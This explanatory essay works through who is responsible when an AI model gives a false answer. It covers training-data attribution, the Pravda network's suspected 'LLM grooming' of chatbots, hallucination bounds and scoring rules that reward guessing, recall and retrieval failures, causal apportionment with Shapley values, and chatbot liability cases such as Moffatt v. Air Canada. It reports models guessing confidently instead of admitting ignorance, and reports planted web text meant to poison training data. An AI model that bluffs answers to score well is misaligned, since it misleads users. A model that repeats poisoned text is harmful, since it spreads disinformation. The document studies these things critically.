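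The study measured agreement, so we can't use it to determine which method is right. It does show that the choice of method is easy to abuse. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a person acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after others have failed to. A developer who wants to blame the retailer's old web page could try a dozen methods and present the one that ranks the page first. A sensible safeguard is for both sides to agree on the method, the set of documents and the cut-off before anyone sees a score, and to disclose every run.

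The scores are best used to shortlist documents for testing. The parties could train a small model with and without the shortlisted documents and compare how often each version makes the false claim. Matlin and colleagues note that even if removing the documents makes the false claim less frequent, this doesn't confirm the theory used to choose them.

### Without the weights or the data

The retailer has neither the model's weights nor its training text, and the customer has even less access. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether outsiders can train a stand-in model and trace its outputs instead, in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They scored each stand-in by how well its attributions predicted the real model's behaviour after retraining on different parts of the data, with 1 as a perfect score.

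When GPT-2 was the real model, a smaller stand-in of the same design scored 0.165, almost as high as GPT-2 itself at 0.169. A stand-in with 3% of the parameters scored 0.10. In a test with images, stand-ins of a very different design did far worse than close relatives of the real model. Training a stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, so being able to question a chatbot doesn't make up for not knowing its design. Even the best scores for text were low, and every test assumed that the outsider had the training data.

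Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of this data, which may name a large website as a source but won't show whether a particular page was included. An outsider can search public web archives for the false claim to learn whether it was available before the model's training ended. Comparing versions of the model can also help. If the claim appears only in the output of versions trained after a certain page went online, that page is a plausible source, although successive versions differ in many other ways.

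### The Pravda network

However, outsiders can often distinguish what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. A dispute about Russian propaganda depends on this distinction. The Pravda network, a group of some 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for the software that gathers text for AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Commentators spoke of "LLM grooming", which means planting text on the web so that models will learn from it.

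Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that explanation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. The references tended to appear when a question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had not covered, a gap the team calls a data void. On their account, the chatbots searched the web and used the network's pages because they found little else.

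The two rates are less contradictory than they look. NewsGuard asked only about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or were written as if by a propagandist. One claim, that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, in Ukraine, dates from February 2025, so a chatbot that repeated it within weeks almost certainly got it from a search. For claims from 2022 or 2023, the date doesn't identify the source, because the network's articles could have reached the chatbots through either training data or a search.

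Switching off search can show whether a false statement depends on the retrieved documents. This is the same test as removing every document from the retailer's document store, and it needs many runs with search on and many with it off.

| Search on | Search off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | No false claim | The search results supplied it |
| False claim | False claim | The weights are enough; the search results may be too |
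| No false claim | False claim | The weights contain it, and search corrects it |

As in the returns case, a refusal doesn't show that the false statement is absent from the model's weights. Leading questions can also mislead, because a model may accept a premise that wasn't in its training data. Asking it about invented rumours of the same type would show how often it does this.

If the false claim came from search, the search operator can block the Pravda network's sites within a day and rerun the questions to check whether the block works. Fixing a model that repeats the claim from memory takes longer, because the developer must change the weights or add a safeguard that catches the claim. The test can still miss one effect of training. A model trained on thousands of Pravda articles might be more likely to repeat claims from another one it retrieves, and this effect wouldn't appear with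 search off because the model would retrieve no articles.

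## When no document contains the falsehood

A chatbot with search switched off can still make a false statement that appears nowhere in its training text. In 2025, a group of researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates. All were wrong, and none was in autumn, when his birthday falls. The training text is very unlikely to have listed all three dates as his birthday.

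The same could happen in the returns case. If the retailer's policy never appeared in the training text and no page reached the model, the assistant might still write "60 days", because that is a plausible deadline for a shop. An influence function would still rank the training documents by their influence on this answer, but none of them would contain the mistake.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

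Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors by comparing two tasks. One is to generate statements. The other is to sort them: given a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If a certain type of statement is impossible to sort, a model that imitates its training text will also generate errors of that type:

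err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of plausible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source text above it.

The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test. A false statement that the model labels valid has at least twice as much probability in the model's output as in the test. When a calibrated model labels true statements invalid, it must give the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the source does, and nearly all of those statements are false.

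Suppose, for example, that the text never mentions a person's birthday. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore labels the true date invalid and gets half of the sorting test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is 364/365, and both figures round to 99.7%.

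For facts like this, which follow no pattern, the group derives a more practical bound from an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays from the same source will belong to people the model has never read about. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts some corrections:

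err ≥ (share appearing once) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion training examples (N) and perfect calibration, 20% becomes 19%. With a million it becomes 8%, and with ten thousand the bound falls below zero, so it rules nothing out. The bound is also of little use for the capitals of countries, which appear often in the text and which models rarely get wrong.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate. It also assumes that users ask about the same things as the training text, in the same proportions. Calibration is the assumption that matters most for responsibility. Pretraining tends to produce it, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo it, so the bound applies to the pretrained model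 and not necessarily to the finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never state a falsehood.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, are more pessimistic. They prove that even an uncalibrated model will very probably produce falsehoods if it produces any statements outside its training data, and that more data alone does not fix this. But they assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for a model that can add, because it can tell a correct sum it has never seen from an incorrect one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every input. In that proof, "I don't know" seems to count as a failure to match, so the result does not contradict the example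 of the database.

Some errors that appear in no document have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. A related model that spells the word out first gets it right. Invented references are harder to explain. Real publications are usually mentioned in many places, so the bound predicts few errors, yet chatbots have often made references up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

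### Scores that reward a guess

The group also claims that finished assistants often guess when they could say "I don't know" because most tests of language models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that the group examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

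Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Oumi also used:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

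When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than the other model but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, their results are nearly the same. The large difference in errors therefore comes mostly from how readily each model guesses rather than from differences in knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, that is 75%. They tested the idea on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and gives no answer if the two disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer that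 cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in a different version that chose the better of the two answers and never abstained.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the fault lies in the architecture. It argues that a model has no means of detecting that it lacks a basis for an answer, so better scoring can't teach it when to abstain. The table suggests otherwise. GPT-5-mini was right in 43% of the answers it chose to give. Telling it to guess added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only about six percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had previously declined. The questions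 it declined were evidently, to a useful degree, the ones it would get wrong. However, more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, so the objection has some force.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the original argument includes both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but no experiment to separate them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply is different. The results for the two OpenAI models partly separate the causes, though the models may also differ in other ways.

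The original paper describes tests that reward guessing as an "epidemic" in the field, which spreads the responsibility widely, though three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that the tests do not directly cause the errors. A developer decides which scores to pursue and which model to release, and it can release one that often declines to answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. Users' tastes also have some influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. The model learns this preference from their ratings, but the developer decides how to use the ratings.

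The deployer has some control too. All four models abstained more often when the question set a higher threshold, so a retailer could tell its assistant not to guess at deadlines. But that instruction would not be enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models guessed so often without the safeguard that they would have scored better by never answering. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing useful.

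### Facts the model has learned but fails to recall

A model may also get a fact wrong even though it learned the right answer in training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions (such as where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club) and with two phrasings of each. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four questions correctly.

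The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26 to 34%. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63% of those from the least visited. Reversed questions were also harder, unless the model could choose from a list that included the right answer.

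When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had previously failed to recall, but they still could not recall 11 to 12% of all the facts. A bad result on any one of four questions was enough to fail a fact, so these percentages should not be read as ordinary error rates. Wikipedia also covers better-known matters than a shop's returns policy, which a model may never have stored.

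An investigator can use the same method. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline from memory but correctly completes the retailer's old terms when given the preceding paragraphs, the developer can't blame a gap in the training text. The investigator can then repeat the customer's question with reasoning switched on. If that corrects the answer and the retailer had switched reasoning off to save money, the retailer's setting is part of the cause.

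### Wrong answers with the right documents

Supplying the right document does not always prevent an error, since some failures in Du's tests survived every edit. One possible reason is that a model relies on what it learned in training over what the document says. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this by giving nine open models lists of Czech and Slovak facts to restate as sentences. Some lists contained false names and dates. When a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born.

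Such cases were unusual. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the list, the average score was only 0.05 lower for altered facts than for true ones. Even that difference may not be real, because Kimi K3, the model that did the scoring, scored true facts higher than human raters did by more than that. The difference was 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro did the scoring, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the scoring model. Telling the models to treat the lists as authoritative had almost no effect.

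The test may understate the problem for well-known facts, because many of the facts it used were obscure and a model's memory can't override a document if the model never learned the fact. Even the best model could tell true, altered and fictional lists apart only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Still, Ahmed and colleagues' models almost always followed an up-to-date document, so a developer or retailer who blames the model's memory for overriding the current returns page would need evidence from reruns.

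A model can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the retrieved text. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how information moved through a small Llama model as it answered questions that required several passages. They drew each answer as a graph, with points for words at successive layers of the model and lines showing how strongly one point contributes to another. For each of three question sets, they compared 500 right answers with 500 wrong ones. The right answers had longer paths, more connections and contributions from many points, while the wrong answers had shorter, more fragmented paths and were dominated by a few points. Another small model, Qwen-3 8B, showed the same differences.

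On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, when the model answered wrongly, it also did less early processing of the question and was influenced more by words in the retrieved text. This would fit an assistant that matched "return a coat" to the old policy page but did not account for the customer asking about today.

A program trained on these graphs recognised the model's wrong answers better than the model itself did, by 11.5% on average. That doesn't prove that the pattern causes the errors, because a hard question could produce both a shallow graph and a wrong answer. To test whether it does, Guo and colleagues strengthened the connections among the question's words and halved the weight of the retrieved text in the early layers, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in the later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions.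 This is better evidence of a cause, but they made all three changes together and tested them on the same questions in which they had found the pattern. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a retailer could not use it on a rented model.

A developer that makes a model give less weight to retrieved text may reduce one type of error but make another more common, since the model may then rely more on its memory.

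### What "the model did it" means

An investigator who has ruled out the documents, the retriever, the instructions and the filters may conclude that the model made the mistake. In a few cases, such as miscounted letters, the investigator can trace the mistake to a specific weakness. More often, the model makes errors of this type at a certain rate, which depends on the subject and on how the developer trained it. For example, *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

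An error rate can still be evidence against someone. However much the two OpenAI models' mistakes overlap, GPT-5-mini avoided at least 72% of the errors that o4-mini made on SimpleQA, mostly by not answering. A customer misled by a model that guesses as readily as o4-mini could argue that a more cautious model, if one was on sale at the time, would probably not have given her a false answer. She would need error rates for questions like hers, because the models answered SimpleQA without searching. The developer could reply that the cautious model also declines some questions the other gets right, and that the retailer knew this when it chose between them.

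## Dividing a cause that is shared

An investigation of the 60-day answer may confirm all three faults: the old page, the bad ranking and the ignored dates. If the assistant gives the false answer only when all three are present, repairing any one would have prevented it. All three therefore pass the but-for test, and the companies still don't know how to divide the cost of a refund.

The test fails in the opposite way when there are more faults than it takes to produce the error. Suppose the search company had also kept a cached copy of the old page, and either copy was enough to produce the 60 days. The retailer can truthfully say that deleting its page would have changed nothing, because the cached copy would still have reached the model. The search company can say the same about its copy. Under the but-for test, neither copy caused the answer, even though the assistant would have written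 30 days if both had been absent. The usual legal example of this problem, called overdetermination, is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed.

Some cases combine the two problems. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the pond contains more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. Only the first firm is a but-for cause, because without it the total would be just 60 units. The other two would therefore pay nothing under the but-for test, even though the first firm could not have killed the fish alone.

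Some lawyers defend the test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "destruction by two fires", it would not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this assumes the conclusion. By the same method, mentioning the victim's hat in the description of an injury would make the hat a cause of it. A developer could likewise define the false output as "60 days, with a link to the old page", which makes the page necessary by definition.

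### Three ways to repair the test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the result, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

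To apply the NESS test to the two copies, the investigator lists conditions that were enough to produce the answer of 60 days without the cached copy: the retailer's page, the customer's question, a retriever that returned the page and a model that followed it. The other conditions on this list would not produce that answer without the page, so the page is a cause. A second list, with the cached copy in place of the page, shows that the copy is a cause too. Fumerton and Kress (2001) write in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider NESS an improvement on Hart and Honoré's account.

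Every condition in the set must actually have been fulfilled. Wright and Puppe imagine a woman who drinks a lethal poison but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison did not kill her, because a victim must still be alive when the poison takes effect to die from it. Similarly, the model might have produced the figure of 60 days from its weights if no page had supplied it. But if it copied the figure from the page, the weights were not a cause. The investigator still has to find out whether it did, and deleting the page won't settle this.

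Halpern and Pearl, two computer scientists, reached similar results by a different method. In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, the investigator first writes down equations for how each fact depends on the others. A fault is then an actual cause of the false answer if it meets three conditions:

1. The fault and the false answer both occurred.
2. Under some change to the other facts, the answer would have depended on the fault. That change must not interfere with the process by which the fault produced the answer.
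3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous.

When the retailer's old page also exists as a cached copy, the investigator imagines removing the cached copy. This doesn't change the assistant's answer of 60 days, but the answer now depends on the retailer's page, so that page is a cause. By the same reasoning, the cached copy is also a cause.

The result depends on which facts the equations include. If they include only that the page was present, that the weights contained the figure and that the assistant wrote 60 days, the page and the weights are both causes. If they also include whether the model copied the figure from the page or recalled it from its weights, and the model copied it, only the page is a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because people can then argue about which description of the events is better. In a dispute between companies, each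 side will have its own description.

Their definition also treats very different situations alike. When two arsonists drop matches in a forest, both are causes, whether one match would have been enough or the fire needed both. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore added a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A fact's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The retailer's page and the cached copy have a degree of 1/2 each. When all three faults in the returns case are necessary, each has a degree of 1.

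Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that these degrees roughly match how people assign responsibility. The degrees need not add up to 1. Eleven voters with 1/6 each total 1.83, and three necessary faults total 3. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a conflict with American tort law, in which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the injury. Under their measure, five more stale copies on the retailer's site would lower the search company's degree from 1/2 to 1/7, even though its own conduct was the same.

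They measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, though none of them knows which. His degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they all thought the bullet equally likely to be in any rifle. A lawyer can also base the calculation on what someone ought to have known. If the retailer gave no thought to old pages, its blame is zero based on its own beliefs, but 0.5 if any competent shop would have seen a 50% chance that the page would be decisive.

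### The returns case in numbers

Real assistants rarely give a false answer always or never, so a more realistic version of the returns case needs rates. In this invented example, the investigator has run the customer's query many times with every combination of the three faults:

| Faults present | Rate of 60-day answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Old page | 0.10 |
| Bad ranking | 0.02 |
| Ignored dates | 0.02 |
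| Old page and bad ranking | 0.50 |
| Old page and ignored dates | 0.20 |
| Bad ranking and ignored dates | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Together, the faults raise the rate from 0.02 to 0.90, an excess of 0.88. The obvious way to divide this excess is to repair one fault at a time:

- Removing the old page lowers the rate by 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.
- Correcting the ranking lowers it by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.
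- Making the model heed the dates lowers it by 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

These reductions add up to 1.98, more than twice the excess, because any one of several repairs would have prevented the same false answers. If each fault is instead added on its own to a faultless system, the old page adds 0.08 and the others add nothing, which leaves 0.80 of the excess unexplained.

The Shapley value, which Randl and colleagues used to score documents, avoids both problems when applied to faults:

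share of a fault = average over all orders of (rate just after adding it − rate just before)

Three faults can be ordered in six ways. If the page comes first, followed by the ranking and then the dates, the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10, 0.50 and finally 0.90. The top row below lists the increases, which are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.40.

| Order of adding the faults | Old page | Bad ranking | Ignored dates |
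|---|---|---|---|
| Page, ranking, dates | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Page, dates, ranking | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ranking, page, dates | 0.48 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ranking, dates, page | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Dates, page, ranking | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Dates, ranking, page | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2.58 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| **Share (total ÷ 6)** | **0.43** | **0.30** | **0.15** |

The shares add up to 0.88. On a refund of $200, the retailer would pay about $98, the search company $68 and the developer $34.

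A court might instead apply an all-or-nothing test and ask whether a fault more probably than not made the difference. If repairs only prevent false answers and never create them, heeding the dates would have prevented 44% of the false answers (0.40 out of 0.90). The court would therefore not hold the developer liable, even though the developer's share of the excess is 17%. The same calculation gives 78% for the ranking and 98% for the page.

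Measuring the rates takes many runs. With 200 for each of the eight combinations, 1,600 in all, sampling error alone makes each share uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction. Ten faults would require more than 200,000 runs. Estimating the shares from a sample of combinations takes fewer runs, but Randl and colleagues had to leave out part of a standard method for doing so, because it assumes that the items are independent and retrieved documents often overlap. The work would not be worthwhile for a claim about one coat, but it might be for a retailer with thousands of similar claims.

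### What the shares depend on

To measure the rate "without bad ranking", the investigator has to substitute a working retriever, and someone has to decide what a working retriever does. Ferey and Dehez's model starts from the "normal course of events", in which no party acts wrongfully. People can disagree about what is normal, and Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that such views are well known to affect what people call a cause.

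The table below recalculates the shares under different assumptions. In every row, the real system, with all its faults, gives the false answer 90% of the time, and the excess to be divided is 0.88. The shares in some rows add up to slightly more or less than 0.88 because of rounding.

| Assumption | Retailer | Search company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A working retriever returns only the newest policy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
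| Ordinary retrievers rank no better than this one | 0.68 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Competent models heed dates no better than this one | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0 |
| The retailer's fault counts as two | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| The search company's fault counts as two | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The search company has the most to gain from this choice. It can argue that ordinary retrievers compare meanings and that the two policies mean nearly the same thing, so its ranking was normal. If a court agrees, it treats the ranking as a background condition and the search company pays nothing. The retailer can reply that both pages had dates and that a working retriever would have returned only the newer one. If the court accepts that argument, the two companies pay equal amounts. Rerunning the system cannot settle the dispute, because the companies disagree about what the search company should have supplied.

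The result also depends on how many faults are counted. Suppose the retailer made two mistakes, leaving the page up and failing to mark it as expired, and correcting either would have made the page harmless. Counting them separately raises the retailer's total from 0.43 to 0.56, although the assistant behaves as before. The retailer could respond by dividing the search company's fault into a search that found the old page and a reranker that ranked it first.

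Counting by company instead of by component prevents this gaming but creates another problem. A company that supplied both the retriever and the model would pay 0.40, less than the 0.45 that two separate companies would pay between them. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a model writes "60 days" whenever at least two passages contain that figure, and it receives two such passages from the retailer and one from the search company's cache. Counting by passage, the search company pays a third of the cost. Counting by company, it pays nothing, because the retailer's two passages are enough on their own and the search company's single passage never changes the result.

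Wright and Puppe disagree even about how the NESS test applies when one contribution is enough on its own and another is too small to be. Wright would count the smaller contribution as a cause because it completes a sufficient set with part of the larger one, but Puppe would not.

The shares also depend on how the query is worded. For some wordings, the old page may need only one of the other two faults to produce the error. Suppose the error rate is 0.90 when the page is present with bad ranking, ignored dates or both, and 0.02 otherwise. The page now has the same role as the firm that poured 50 units into the pond. Repairing only the ranking or only the model would not lower the error rate, but the Shapley shares are still 0.59 for the retailer and 0.15 each for the search company and the developer. Those two could each object to paying for a fault whose repair alone would have made no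 difference, and if both objections succeeded, the retailer would pay everything.

Both patterns occurred in Du's experiment, where some failures needed two repairs together and others needed only one of the two. A settlement covering thousands of customers would therefore need shares averaged over the questions they asked, rather than shares based on the coat query alone.

### Whether to use the shares to settle costs

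Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, and the party that pays can then claim the others' shares. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for setting those shares. Otherwise, judges usually set them by impression, and Ferey and Dehez complain that courts do not always divide such losses on clear and consistent principles.

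The Shapley value suits this task. The shares add up to the whole loss. Two faults with the same effect in every combination get the same share, and a fault that never changes the outcome gets none. For example, if three people push a car off a mountain while a fourth person speeds on a distant highway, the speeding driver gets no share. In the returns case as first calculated, no company pays more than it would have saved by repairing its own fault. The parties also have to state their assumptions, so a search company that wants to pay nothing has to argue openly that its retriever was normal.

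Some lawyers have doubted that such a measure is possible. Ferey and Dehez quote the French jurist Boris Starck, who wrote in 1970 that there is no conceivable criterion for assessing the causal influence of the factors behind a harm. The Shapley value is a candidate for such a criterion, but the table of alternative assumptions gives Starck's view some support.

A deeper objection is that legal responsibility depends on breached duties, which a causal share does not measure. Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, asks whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful part of that behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether some principle still excuses the defendant. Only the second question is about causation. Wright's later article, *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), also separates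 both causation and legal responsibility from ultimate liability.

Suppose the developer had promised the retailer in writing that its model always follows the most recent document. That would be a strong reason to make the developer pay more. If it had instead warned the retailer that the model often fails to do this, that would be a strong reason to make it pay less. The developer's share is 0.15 in both cases, because the eight rates are the same.

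The economists give each party a weight for how badly it behaved. Ferey and Dehez argue that this weighted Shapley value matches the approach in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that recommends dividing a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. Bruno Deffains explains in a preface to their paper that French law also looks at both the gravity of each fault and its causal role.

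The weights apply only to the part of the excess that faults produce together. The old page alone accounts for 0.08, which stays with the retailer. Another 0.40 appears only when the page and the bad ranking are both present, 0.10 only when the page and the ignored dates are, and the last 0.30 only with all three. Equal weights split each of these amounts equally and give the original shares. If the retailer's weight is 2 and the others' is 1, the retailer pays

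0.08 + (2/3 × 0.40) + (2/3 × 0.10) + (2/4 × 0.30) = 0.56

The search company pays 0.21 and the developer 0.11. Counting the retailer's fault as two gave the same shares, so deciding how many faults to list can have the same effect as deciding how serious they were.

The formula does not determine the weights. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, prove that weighted Shapley values give divisions to which no group of wrongdoers can object, and that every such division corresponds to some set of weights. A judge could therefore divide the loss by instinct and find matching weights afterwards. The rates still limit the division. In the returns case, depending on the weights, the developer's share can range from 0 to 0.40, the search company's from 0 to 0.70, and the retailer's from 0.08 to 0.88. A judge who wanted to charge the developer more than 0.40, perhaps because it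 had broken a written promise, would need a reason other than the developer's part in causing the answer.

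## Whose statement it is in law

The customer with the coat doesn't have to prove any of these shares. She can sue the retailer alone, and the court can start by asking whose statement "60 days" was. If it was the retailer's, the retailer must answer to her, and the court may never ask which component failed. The three companies can settle their dispute later. This approach is simple when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company itself, but harder to apply when a search engine summarises other people's pages. In 2026 one German court ruled against Google in such a case, and four days later another ruled in its favour.

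### An airline and its chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

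In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

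Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not investigate why the chatbot was wrong. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave little evidence about how the chatbot worked, and a company with records of careful testing might have a stronger defence.

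The retailer is in much the same position as Air Canada, but the customer must still show that the false answer caused her a loss, which finding the source of the error does not prove. If she asked on day 10, a correct answer would have left her 20 days to return the coat. If she asked on day 35, the deadline had already passed, and she lost nothing by relying on the wrong figure. She would then need another argument, such as that the answer was a promise the retailer must keep.

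Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new legal form, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. But legal personhood for its chatbot would not by itself have freed Air Canada from liability, because an airline is also liable for what its human employees tell customers.

### Google and the two publishers

Air Canada had written its own fares page, whereas Google summarises other people's pages, and German law has long treated search engines leniently for that reason. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect liability. A company is directly liable if its own conduct violates someone's rights, and indirectly liable if it contributes to a violation by someone else. Under indirect liability, a search engine that merely lists links has to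 act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed this rule for search results in 2018. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators can't investigate millions of pages whose authors they don't know. In 2013, the court had held a search engine operator responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggested, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. In Munich, Google relied on both decisions.

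The Munich case concerned a publishing house with 12 brands and one of its subsidiaries. When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and included advice on what to do about it. It also connected the publishers with other firms and claimed that they often changed their names to avoid being identified.

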